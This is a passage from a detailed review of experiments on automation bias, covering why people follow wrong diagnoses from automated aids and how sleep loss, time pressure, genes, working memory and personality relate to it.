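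The higher figure counts most against the idea of a fixed minority of susceptible people. Such a minority can't make up a fifth of one group and three quarters of another unless the groups consisted of very different people, and nothing in their recruitment suggests that they did. People may still differ in how easily they follow wrong advice, as the gap between 49 and 89 percent implies. But how many follow it must depend heavily on what errors they have seen the aid make, how well they know the system and how much work it takes to expose the error.

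## The 2012 experiments: who checked, who did not, and who looked without noticing

Manzey and colleagues followed the 2008 studies with two more AutoCAMS experiments, published in 2012. The first included a group that worked without an aid, which the experiment with Elepfandt had lacked. In the second, the researchers questioned students right after they accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, to find out why some people open all the evidence against a diagnosis and still accept it.

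### Three kinds of aid, and a group without one

Experiment 1 had 56 engineering students, who learned to diagnose and manage the faults by hand in a 4.5-hour session and then passed a written test. On the second day the researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 14. Three groups had the diagnostic aid, in versions that gave the same diagnoses but took over different amounts of the job. These three groups worked by hand for 40 minutes and then with the aid for three 40-minute blocks. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the 19th.

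| Group | What the aid did after an alarm | Misdiagnosed the last fault |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | Named the fault | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and advice | Also listed the steps to take | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and repair | Also carried out the steps once the student confirmed | 5 of 14 |
| No aid | Nothing | 1 of 14 |

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43 percent) followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. If the aid had no effect, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about one time in 50. If the aided students had made mistakes at the unaided group's rate, about three of them would have gone wrong without any advice, so the aid misled about 15 of the 18. The estimate of three is rough, because one error among 14 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to about a third.

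Even so, students did better with the aid than without it. They got nearly all of the 18 faults that the aid diagnosed correctly right, compared with about 91 percent for the unaided group. Over all 19 faults, that comes to roughly 18.6 correct for an aided student and 17.3 for an unaided one.

Fewer students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid also made the repairs than in either of the other two aided groups. Manzey and colleagues had expected the opposite, that students would follow wrong advice more often when the aid did more of the work. The students whose aid made the repairs did accept diagnoses faster, in about 21 seconds compared with 28 in the other two groups. With the most complex faults, they tended to open the necessary readings but skip the last step of the check, adjusting the system to see how it responded. Manzey and colleagues link this to these students never having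 to operate the controls after sending a repair order.

Groups of 14 are too small to settle whether the type of aid matters. The researchers would have needed about 185 students in each group to reliably detect a true difference between 36 and 50 percent. Evidence from other tasks suggests that the type of aid does matter. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) described a meta-analysis in which people did better with more extensive automation while it worked and worse when it failed. He compared this to taller trees falling harder.

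### Eleven students who had opened everything

Of the 18 followers, only seven had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. As a group, the followers had not checked significantly less than the students who caught the error.

During earlier faults, both groups had spent about the same time on each reading. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, the students who caught the error spent longer on each reading, while the followers kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues conclude that the students who slowed down had noticed that the readings didn't match the diagnosis. They think the followers kept checking as they had been trained to, but no longer paid attention to the readings they opened.

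Noticing the contradiction probably made people slow down, not the other way round. If so, the difference in pace identifies the followers only once the error is under way, and timing every student over the previous 18 faults would not have predicted who would follow the wrong advice. In the experiment with Elepfandt, by contrast, the later followers had been checking less from the start.

One reason may be that these students' scores had little room to differ. They opened 93.5 percent of the necessary readings on average while the aid was working, and this figure did not decline over the session. When nearly everybody scores close to the maximum, the scores can't separate people well, even if some are much more careful than others.

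The pace of the clicks still can't show whether the 11 participants missed the contradiction or saw it and immediately dismissed it, so the researchers added questions to Experiment 2.

### Questions immediately after the decision

In Experiment 2, 88 engineering students all used the version of the aid that also made the repairs. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to one another. That relation matters because comparing two readings is sometimes the only way to tell two similar faults apart.

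Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. The researchers used the click log and the answers to sort them into three groups by how they made the error.

| Route | Necessary readings opened | What the student could report | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | Not all | Not needed to classify the error | 6 |
| Looking without noticing | All | Did not correctly recall what they had seen | 4 |
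| Overruling the evidence | All | Knew that the readings contradicted the aid | 1 |

Three of the four students who looked without noticing said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The fourth couldn't recall how two readings compared, although he had opened both, according to the log. The student who knew of the contradiction gave no clear reason for following the aid anyway.

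Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked. Four failures out of five is a very different rate from four out of 77, and chance is not a plausible explanation even with so few people. It also shows that the questions were not simply too hard. (The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, since Reichenbach and colleagues describe the failure among the 77 as not recalling which readings they had checked, and the failure among the followers as not recalling what the readings had shown.)

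The harder problem is that the students answered after they had decided. Rejecting a diagnosis because the nitrogen flow is low gives a student good reason to remember the flow, whereas a student who accepts a diagnosis that implies a standard flow may later "remember" one, much as Mosier's pilots recalled signs of a fire that had never appeared. A student who had seen the low value and ignored it might also have been reluctant to admit it. Some students who didn't report the contradiction may therefore have noticed it at the time.

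The wrong answers are also ambiguous. The aid's diagnosis implied standard flow, so the three students may have read the display as showing what they expected, which would be closer to confirmation bias than to inattention. But operators also see standard flow most of the time, so a student who had taken nothing in would probably guess it. Manzey and colleagues had considered confirmation bias unlikely in Experiment 1 because the students were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the aid. That argument is stronger against misunderstanding than against seeing what one expects.

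They compare the effect to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking at. They also cite a 2007 study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, in which pilots in a simulator looked at the indicator of the flight system's current mode and still made an error about it. Sarter's team tracked the pilots' eyes, whereas the AutoCAMS log records only that a student opened a reading. The student could have been looking at something else while it was on the screen.

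Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed the wrong advice had opened every reading needed to check it. If most of those 16 did fail to take in the readings, an employer who audits whether operators open the right displays will pass many people who are about to follow wrong advice. Making operators open more displays won't help these people much. They would have to use the values, for example by writing down what they expect to see before they look.

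### What one earlier failure changed

Experiment 2 also tested how experience with the aid affects whether people follow its advice. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session as well as at the end. Within each half, some had five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and others had 20. Each group had 22 students. The researchers told all of them to expect five 30-minute blocks, so that nobody could tell when the session would end.

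| Earlier experience with the aid | Followed after 5 correct diagnoses | Followed after 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

One earlier failure cut the share of followers from about 20 percent to about 5 percent. The researchers report this difference as significant, but an exact test, which suits such small counts, puts it right at the usual threshold: chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 20. The checking data make the effect more convincing. In the two groups that worked longest, students who had met the early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, against 92.0 percent for those who had not, so they skipped about a third as many.

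When the aid first failed, fewer students followed its wrong advice after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. The researchers had expected the opposite. They reasoned that each correct diagnosis raises trust, that trust leads people to check less, and that this habit strengthens itself because checking less brings no penalty as long as the aid keeps working. The observed decrease could easily be due to chance, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 36 percentage points to a rise of about 11. A modest increase is therefore possible but a large one is unlikely, at least over a two-hour session.

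How much the students checked also did not depend closely on how much they trusted the aid. They rated their trust on a ten-point scale, in a question that the researchers had hidden among 17 others. After an early failure, trust dropped sharply and was still low five correct diagnoses later. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the single error. But the students' checking stayed at nearly the same high level throughout, even when their trust had largely recovered, so a questionnaire on trust would have been a poor measure of how carefully they were working.

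The effect is probably limited to the kind of failure a person has experienced, as the missed alarms in the 2008 training by Bahner and colleagues suggest.

### First failures in another laboratory

An operator may make an error after the aid fails because the aid misled them, or because they got out of practice while it was doing the work. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separated these two causes in a similar life-support task. The aid worked perfectly on several faults, then gave wrong advice to one group and disappeared without warning for another. A control group never had an aid.

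Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. Lack of practice should have done similar damage in both cases, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Students whose aid had disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Separate groups matter for this comparison because a person who has already met one failure expects another. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when a diagnosis is less certain, so that the operator has a reason to examine it more closely.

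This supports the Berlin finding that the advice itself causes most of the errors, but the two laboratories have ties. Wickens has published with Manzey and Onnasch, and his group used their software, AutoCAMS, in a closely related experiment reported by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. After 30 to 40 minutes of instruction and a five-minute practice run, 49 people worked with AutoCAMS either early in the morning or late in the afternoon. The time of day made no significant difference to their accuracy.

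Accuracy, measured as the share of a person's submitted repairs that were correct, averaged 0.89 when the aid was right and 0.17 when the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis. It averaged 0.66 when the aid was later unavailable, so most people had some ability to diagnose a fault on their own.

Clegg and colleagues don't report how many people followed the aid, but the average score gives a rough limit. A person who sends the right repair first and then stops scores 1. If the average is 0.17, no more than 17 percent of people can have scored 1, so about 83 percent or more made at least one wrong repair. Nearly all of those wrong repairs must have come before the right one, because there is little reason to send another repair once the fault is fixed. Some people may have chosen a wrong repair other than the one the aid suggested, but the share who followed the aid was still probably far higher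 than the 20 percent in Experiment 2, where students had trained for hours and passed a 45-minute practical test.

Telling people to be attentive seems to have had less effect than training them. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) gave participants one of two sets of instructions, one of which made them feel more engaged and accountable. When the aid first failed, everyone's diagnoses got worse, and there were few differences between the two groups.

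Better displays may do more. In his 2021 talk, Wickens described research by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. They worked with an aid that resolved conflicts between aircraft perfectly for several blocks, then recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one plane too close to another. Half of them had a view from above and an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes from the side. The failure harmed their performance much less than it harmed the performance of the other half, who had only the view from above. In terms of the three routes, the extra display made the contradiction easier to check and harder to overlook.

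### Were the followers more prone?

Nearly all participants neglected some checks, but only a minority followed the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues inferred from this that some individuals are more prone to automation bias.

Chance could easily produce that pattern, given how often the students checked. Suppose every student is identical and opens each necessary reading with a probability of 0.92, the average for those who worked longest without a failure. If each diagnosis needs three readings, a student has 60 chances to skip one over 20 correct diagnoses. The probability of skipping none is 0.92^60, or less than 1 percent, so almost every student will skip at least one. But the probability of an incomplete check on any single diagnosis is only 1 − 0.92³, or 22 percent, which is close to the 20 percent who followed the wrong advice at a first failure.

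The students may still have differed from one another. The four who looked without noticing might be habitually inattentive, or their minds might have wandered for ten seconds. The experiment can't distinguish a lasting trait from a momentary lapse, because each person faced only one final wrong diagnosis and the groups numbered six, four and one.

The researchers also didn't test any personal characteristic. They interpret their results as support for the model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, in which the errors arise from a mix of personal, situational and automation-related characteristics. But their two experiments varied only the aid and the students' experience with it. They had trust ratings from before the final failure but don't report whether the followers had trusted the aid more than the others did.

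Half of the students in Experiment 2 received two wrong diagnoses, so they could have provided more direct evidence. The paper reports how many followed the second diagnosis but not how many followed the first. A count of how many of these 44 students followed both, one or neither would have been a first test of whether the same people err repeatedly. The test would have been weak, because only two students followed the second diagnosis and the earlier failure had made the whole group more careful.

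*Transparent systems, opaque results* used a different task and included repeated errors, which make it possible to see whether individuals differed in how often they followed wrong advice. Participants decided whether to accept the manoeuvres recommended by an aid called Caskade, which was wrong on eight trials. They followed its advice on about 57 percent of those trials and on 75 percent of the trials where it was right. The standard errors for the two groups imply that individual rates of following wrong advice had standard deviations of about 29 and 34 percentage points. If everyone in a group had been equally likely to follow it, chance alone would have produced about 17 or 18. Participants therefore differed by more than chance can explain, but they followed wrong advice more often than not, so the people who stood out may have been the ones who resisted it.

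## The same task after a night without sleep

In 2011 the Berlin group published an AutoCAMS experiment on sleep loss. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis during the day, 7 of 16 students followed it. When the first wrong diagnosis came in the early morning, after the students had been awake for more than 20 hours, only 1 of 16 followed it. The result surprised the researchers, who had thought tired people might check less to save effort.

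The 32 engineering students had four hours of training and passed a 45-minute test. Each then worked two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 to 8 a.m. They had to get up at eight on both days, and a motion sensor recorded whether they did. Each session had five 40-minute blocks with six faults per block. The students worked by hand in the first and last blocks and with the aid in the middle three. The aid only named the fault for half of the students, and also made the repair for the other half.

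The aid diagnosed all 18 faults correctly in the first session and the next 18 in the second. It then misdiagnosed one extra fault.

| Students | First session | Second session, with the wrong diagnosis | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Night | Day | 7 (44%) |
| 16 | Day | Night | 1 (6%) |

A split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in 27. The groups are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of about 7 to 61 percentage points. The version of the aid that students used made no difference.

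The daytime figure is almost the same as the 43 percent in the first of the 2012 experiments. The night figure is close to the 5 percent of students who followed a wrong diagnosis after they had already encountered one. A night without sleep therefore seems to have protected students from following wrong advice about as well as seeing the aid fail.

### How the tired students protected themselves

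The students did feel tired. On a seven-point scale of sleepiness they averaged 4.7 at night and 2.4 during the day, and their reactions in a simple test were about 16 milliseconds slower at night. But they checked the aid's diagnoses more carefully at night. They opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent during the day, and took 22.7 seconds to send a repair order instead of 19.6.

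The researchers explain this with psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model, in which people who feel impaired put more effort into their most important task and let their performance on less important ones decline. The students rated their effort higher at night, and they diagnosed as many faults correctly as during the day. They became slower at clicking the connection symbol as the night went on, but kept up their performance on the other secondary task.

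At night, students whose aid made the repairs worked as fast as during the day while they had the aid. They were considerably slower when they had to diagnose faults by hand again in the last block.

The model fits these results, but it would also have fitted the opposite result. An earlier study by Hockey's group had found that people who had lost sleep sampled less information while monitoring a system, which also counts as compensation because it saves effort. The Berlin researchers acknowledged beforehand that they couldn't clearly predict which would happen. Their other explanations are that sleep loss may make people less willing to take risks, or that the students may have opened readings partly to keep themselves awake. If they were trying to stay awake, the effect might disappear in a busier job, where people don't need extra activity to stay alert.

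### The seven who followed during the day

Among the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day, the seven who followed it had opened 75.5 percent of the necessary readings on average, compared with 94.9 percent for the other nine. The followers checked less as the session went on, while the others stayed careful. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, the followers opened 61.5 percent of the necessary readings and the others opened all of them.

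The figures of 75.5 and 94.9 percent appear to include the wrong diagnosis, which the researchers analysed alongside the three blocks of correct ones. If all four counted equally, the followers opened about 80 percent of the necessary readings while the aid was still right, and the others opened about 93 percent. This gap is smaller, but it is better evidence that the students differed, because it existed before anybody made the error.

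The gap at the final fault is harder to interpret. A student who skips a necessary reading lacks the evidence to reject the diagnosis, so those who rejected it were bound to have high scores. The researchers also grouped students by what they did at that fault, and anyone who happened to be careless then was likely to be counted as a follower. This would lower the followers' average there even if nobody's habits had changed, so it may explain some of the apparent decline.

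The gap between followers and the rest had not widened significantly in the experiment with Elepfandt, and most followers in the first of the 2012 experiments had opened every necessary reading. Here at most four of the seven followers can have done so, because five would have raised their average above 61.5 percent. These students had seen 36 correct diagnoses, twice as many as the students in 2012, and so had more time to relax, which may explain the decline. The difference could also be chance, since one experiment had seven followers and the other 18.

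### Was it the night, or the order of the sessions?

Every student who saw the wrong diagnosis during the day had worked the night session a week earlier, and those who saw it at night had all worked the day session first. The two groups therefore differed in session order as well as in how tired they were at the end.

The checking scores suggest that the order of the sessions mattered. By the estimate above, the 16 students who had their day session second opened about 87 percent of the necessary readings during that session. All 32 students averaged 92 percent during the day, so the 16 who had their day session first must have opened about 97 percent, the same as the average for all students at night. Since these students checked that thoroughly while rested, the drop seems to have come from rested students who had already used the aid for a session.

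Experience alone can't explain it either, because the students who worked their second session at night had just as much. They must have opened at least 94 percent of the necessary readings that night, because the overall average was 97 percent and the other half of the students could have opened at most 100 percent. Perhaps people relax only when they are both rested and used to an aid that has always been right. Or perhaps the day session felt easy after the night one.

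The gap between 87 and 97 percent is large enough to produce most of the difference in followers. If a complete check takes three readings and students skip readings at random, about a third of checks are incomplete at 87 percent. That would leave five or six students in 16 without all the evidence, compared with one or two at 97 percent.

### A changing state and a lasting trait

If only a fixed group of students ever followed wrong advice, each half of the experiment should have had about four of the eight followers, whatever the time of day. The actual split was seven and one, which is evidence against a fixed group. The conditions of the session changed how many people erred without any change in the people themselves, as did the instructions that made some of Skitka's participants feel accountable.

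The students may still have differed in lasting ways. Suppose sleep loss makes everyone more careful by the same amount. The least careful student by day would still be the least careful at night, but might now check just enough to catch the error. Far fewer students would follow the wrong advice, and the one who still did would also have followed it when rested. A test of checking habits given on an ordinary morning would then identify the right person for the night shift.

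The same totals could come from people who respond to tiredness differently. Some students who skip readings when rested might become very careful at night, while others who are reliable during the day might start making mistakes. The morning test would then misidentify which students are unreliable at night.

These cases can't be told apart from this experiment, because each student met only one wrong diagnosis, in one of the two sessions. The researchers had every student's checking scores from both sessions, but they report only averages. A correlation between the day and night scores would have shown whether the same students checked least each time.

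### Later tests of tiredness

Clegg and colleagues had participants use AutoCAMS at 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. They did not keep the early group awake all night, so they could separate the effect of the time of day from that of lost sleep. Before the aid first failed, the early group still looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the afternoon group did. The early group also took more steps to check the wrong diagnosis than they had taken with a correct one, whereas the afternoon group took no more than before.

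This extra care did not make their repairs significantly more accurate. After such brief instruction, some of them may have opened the right readings without knowing what they meant.

In a second task, participants steered, managed fuel, answered radio calls and watched for warning lights. When the steering was difficult, they also did worse in the early morning, noticing 64 percent of the red lights at 5 a.m. compared with 85 percent at 5 p.m. Hockey's model would predict this decline, because participants in earlier research had rated watching the lights as boring and unimportant.

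In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 36 trained, active-duty military personnel do a task from their jobs, searching sonar images of the sea floor for threats, while they stayed awake for more than 24 hours. An aid circled possible targets, some of them wrongly, and the participants accepted or rejected each one.

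| Session with the aid | Wrong cues accepted |
|---|---|
| Rested (7 a.m. or 6 p.m.) | 26.8% |
| Half past midnight | 21.2% |
| 7 a.m. the next day | 23.1% |

Smith and colleagues conclude that fatigue did not change how people used the aid. Their statistical test was inconclusive, since the data were almost equally likely whether or not the rate of accepting wrong cues had changed. Practice may also explain the small drop in that rate. Participants who used the aid in their first session accepted 31 percent of the wrong cues, while those who first used it that evening after a session without it accepted 23 percent, about the same as all participants did later in the night.

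Tiredness did not make these operators noticeably more likely to accept wrong cues. Unlike the Berlin students, who had slowed down, they sped up, finishing the search in 73 minutes on the second morning compared with 103 when rested. They also became more confident in their false alarms. They trusted the aid less, but accepted its correct cues about as often as before. For security reasons, Smith and colleagues do not disclose how often the aid was wrong, so outsiders can't work out whether a few participants accepted most of the wrong cues.

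### When there is no time to compensate

The Berlin students spent about three extra seconds on each diagnosis at night. People under time pressure can't compensate by taking longer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology professionals, who estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each. For half of the images, they had a ten-second countdown.

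The researchers counted how often a wrong AI estimate led someone to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share of tumour cells was above or below 25 percent, a threshold used in genetic testing. It happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it, or about 7 percent each time. (The 280 include cases where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate among people who could have been misled was higher.)

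The countdown made people rely more on the AI. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A shift that small often leaves a yes-or-no judgement unchanged. An expert who first estimated 60 percent and then saw an AI estimate of 10 percent would settle on 36 percent without the countdown and 33 percent with it, both above the threshold. If the expert had first estimated 40 percent, the final estimate would drop from just under 26 percent to just under 24 percent, which falls below the threshold and reverses the judgement.

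When the AI misled people, their final estimates were off by 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each condition had only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely in both, so a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five.

Findings are mixed on whether people rely more on an aid when hurried. In one condition of Rieger and Manzey (2020), participants had only 4.5 seconds to screen each X-ray image of luggage. Rosbach and colleagues cite that study as an example of people relying on the aid less when time was short, and a 2008 study as an example of people relying on it more. They suggest that the effect depends on the task. Time pressure in a pathology department also usually comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a countdown, so a pathologist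 can hurry through an easy image to spend longer on a doubtful one.

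## Genes, memory and personality as predictors

Genes, working memory and personality are more stable than tiredness, which changes from one shift to the next and so can't help an employer decide whom to hire. Researchers can also measure all three before a person has used an aid. Unlike the answers Skitka's students gave on questionnaires after their trials, genes can't be affected by having followed a wrong recommendation.

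### One gene and 40 wrong recommendations

Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, studied a gene for an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine. Both substances carry signals in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). The researchers expected people with a less active enzyme, and so more dopamine relative to norepinephrine, to resist wrong advice better.

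The researchers tested the DNA of 795 people at two places in the gene and chose 100 young adults from the extremes. Fifty had two copies of the low-activity variant at both places, and the other 50 had two copies of the high-activity variant at both.

The task simulated military command. Participants saw a map of enemy units, friendly units and a headquarters, and had ten seconds to choose the most dangerous enemy and the artillery unit to engage it. An aid recommended a pair, and participants could click a button to see the distances between the recommended units and the headquarters. They did 50 trials without the aid, then 50 in which it was always right. In the last 200 trials it was right 80 percent of the time, so each person received 40 wrong recommendations.

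| Correct decisions | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid that was always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| 80% reliable aid, when right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| 80% reliable aid, when wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The two groups performed almost equally well except when the advice was wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues measure automation bias as the drop from the third row to the fourth, about 15 percentage points in the high-activity group. But that group had made only 82.5 percent of decisions correctly without the aid, so wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about seven points compared with having no advice. The low-activity group did slightly better with wrong advice than with none, probably because they had practised more by then.

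The low-activity group also opened the distances more than twice as often as the other group when the recommendation was wrong, but both groups opened them equally rarely when it was right. People can single out wrong recommendations for checking only if something has already made them suspicious. The map was in view throughout, so these participants may have noticed that the recommended units looked too far apart and clicked to confirm it. By contrast, the followers in the experiment with Elepfandt had checked less even while the aid was right.

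### Can a single gene matter this much?

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the direct comparison of accuracy under wrong advice, the groups differed by about 0.73 standard deviations, so genotype accounts for 12 percent of the variance among these 100 people. The test also implies that accuracy varied widely among people with the same genotype, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, compared with about six expected from chance over 40 trials.

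Parasuraman and colleagues also tested whether wrong advice lowered accuracy more in one group than in the other. The result implies a standard deviation of only about eight points, which would mean that people with the same genotype hardly differed beyond chance. The first test uses nearly the same numbers but implies that some people of either genotype followed many more wrong recommendations than others did, so the two tests can't both be right. Each person's score out of 40 would show which is correct, and would also be good evidence on whether automation bias is concentrated in a minority, but the paper reports only group averages.

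Even if the 12 percent is right, it comes from comparing opposite extremes. If one person in eight had one of the two extreme combinations and everybody else scored halfway between them, genotype would explain less than 2 percent of the variance among ordinary applicants.

The result for checking is even larger, with genotype accounting for 48 percent of the variance in how often participants opened the distances when the advice was wrong. That would be an extraordinarily large effect for a single gene. Twin studies suggest that working memory is strongly heritable, but heritable mental abilities usually depend on many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect.

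Studies of single genes have a poor record in psychology, partly because small studies can reliably detect only large effects. When the true effect is tiny, the small studies that do find something tend to exaggerate it. With 50 people in each group, the difference has to be about 0.56 standard deviations for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Many early findings about single genes shrank or disappeared in larger samples. Parasuraman and colleagues note that researchers had linked COMT, another gene that affects dopamine, to working memory and the control of attention, but that meta-analyses found the links relatively weak and inconsistent.

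Parasuraman and colleagues had no second sample in which to test their finding. They called for replication, preferably with more people, before anyone used genes to select operators. Other research on the gene can't replace a direct replication. For example, Shalev, Vangkilde and colleagues, in *Dissociable Catecholaminergic Modulation of Visual Attention*, recruited 125 people by genotype at one of the same two sites, but studied visual attention rather than how people respond to wrong advice.

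### Working memory

Parasuraman and colleagues thought the gene probably affected decisions through working memory, but they couldn't test this because they had no memory scores for their participants. A memory test would be simpler to use than a genetic one, and would measure something closer to the ability the job requires.

Ericka Rovira, Richard Pak and Anne McLaughlin measured working memory and varied the degree of automation, meaning how much of the job the aid takes over. A low-degree aid might only organise the information, while a high-degree aid might recommend what to do. According to a summary by Pak's laboratory, catlab (2016), in *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust*, a higher degree of automation helped people when it was correct and harmed them when it was wrong, especially those with lower working memory, who also trusted the automation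 more.

One explanation is that checking a recommendation takes more memory than accepting it. In the military task, the operator has to keep one distance in mind while judging another and remember which rule decides a tie. If the aid only displays the distances, everyone has to compare them to get an answer, but if it recommends a pair of units, an operator who finds the comparison hard can skip it. Skipping it leads to an error only when the recommendation is wrong.

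The higher trust might be part of the same process. People who find a task difficult have good reason to value help, and if an aid is right more often than they are, it is sensible to follow it even though they will sometimes make errors as a result. Working memory may therefore predict who follows wrong advice even if these people are not credulous.

The summary gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell from it how many followers a memory test would identify. Working memory also doesn't predict complacency in every experiment. *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults* (Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2016) described declining working memory as a leading explanation for older adults' overdependence on automation, and noted that nobody had tested it. But when younger and older adults used an aid in a targeting task, the age groups did not differ significantly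 in complacency, and working memory did not predict it.

More evidence exists on how working memory relates to performance in general. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020) combined earlier studies to help the US Air Force decide which abilities to test in recruits. When people used automation, their performance had an average correlation of 0.43 with working memory and 0.52 with spatial ability.

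Those are strong correlations for personnel selection, but they concern overall performance, most of which usually happens while the aid is right. A characteristic could therefore strongly affect commission errors but barely affect total performance. In the genetic study, the groups differed by 11 percentage points under wrong advice but by only 2.3 points over all 200 trials with the 80 percent reliable aid. With an aid that was right 99 percent of the time, the same groups would have differed by about 0.3 points overall.

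People with good working memory do better at many demanding tasks, with or without an aid, so a correlation between working memory and overall performance doesn't show that they are better at rejecting wrong advice. To test that, researchers have to compare the same people's performance with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice.

### Asking people whether they would check

A questionnaire is easier to give than a memory test. Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published the Complacency Potential Rating Scale in 1993 to measure how prone people are to complacency. People rate their agreement with statements about particular kinds of automation, for example that automatic landing has made flying safer, or that they would rather deposit money at a cash machine than with a teller.

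Agreeing with these statements mostly indicates trust in technology. Such agreement may also be correct, since automatic landing systems could well have made flying safer. Among 475 online workers who answered the 12 published items, scores correlated at 0.54 with a general measure of trust in machines. The correlation with how often the workers said they would monitor automation in imagined situations was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

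The original analysis sorted the items into four groups, representing confidence, reliance, trust and safety, but used answers from only 139 people. The answers of the 475 workers fit neither that division nor the assumption that all the items measure one thing.

The same workers also tried out a revised scale, published in 2019, which has ten items and avoids naming devices that may go out of date. One subscale has four items about handing over tasks when life is busy and a fifth about distractions. The other five items are about monitoring, for example whether it is a waste of time to watch an automated system constantly. Scores on the two subscales correlated at only 0.14, so people who like to delegate work to machines do not necessarily object to watching them.

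Workers who saw less value in monitoring said they would do less of it in situations such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot of a full passenger jet. The correlation was −0.38, which accounts for about 14 percent of the variance. The old scale was a much weaker predictor.

But the workers filled in both questionnaires at one sitting, and someone who has just agreed that constant monitoring wastes time may want to sound consistent a few minutes later. The workers did not use an automated system or receive any wrong advice, so the result shows only that an attitude predicts a stated intention. For the attitude to predict commission errors too, people would have to check as rarely as they say they would, and the checks they skip would have to be the ones that expose the error.

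Lower trust in an aid may not lead people to check it more. Manzey and colleagues found that students kept checking carefully after an early failure even when their trust in the aid had largely recovered. In the 2012 genetic study, by contrast, participants who trusted the aid less checked it more (correlation −0.64). But they rated their trust after each block of trials, so catching the aid's errors may have lowered their trust.

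Brady and colleagues also wanted to estimate how personal characteristics relate to complacency, but could not find enough studies with comparable measures.

### Personality

The most common personality tests measure five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Conscientious people are careful and self-disciplined, agreeable people are cooperative and trusting, and neurotic people are prone to anxiety. The other two traits are extraversion and openness to experience. Brady and colleagues estimated how each trait relates to performance with automation and to performance on tests of monitoring and multitasking.

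| Average correlation with | Using automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

Few studies had tested personality with automation, and the estimates are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.42 for conscientiousness and from −0.44 to 0.36 for extraversion, so extraverts could be considerably worse or better than other people. Many of the studies used very short questionnaires, which measure personality less reliably and so tend to make real correlations look weaker.

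Careful people may check automated advice more and follow it less, but the negative correlation with multitasking suggests that their attention to detail can be a handicap when they have too much to do. Brady and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Lin in which conscientious people relied less on automation under a heavy workload and performed worse. They may have followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected good ones or left other tasks undone.

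Agreeableness correlated with performance at 0.15, and agreeable people also trusted automation more. This doesn't mean that agreeable people are better at resisting wrong advice. Suppose an aid is right 90 percent of the time. An operator who always accepts its advice makes 90 percent of decisions correctly but follows every wrong recommendation. Another operator ignores the aid and makes 80 percent of decisions correctly. The first operator performs better overall, so selecting operators for overall performance would favor the only one of the two with automation bias.

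*Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction* (Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang, 2024) came closer to measuring whether operators follow automated advice. In the study, 52 university students kept a drifting circle on target with a joystick while watching for people in sets of four photographs. An imperfect aid announced "danger" or "safe" for each set. To check its answer, the students had to switch away from the joystick task.

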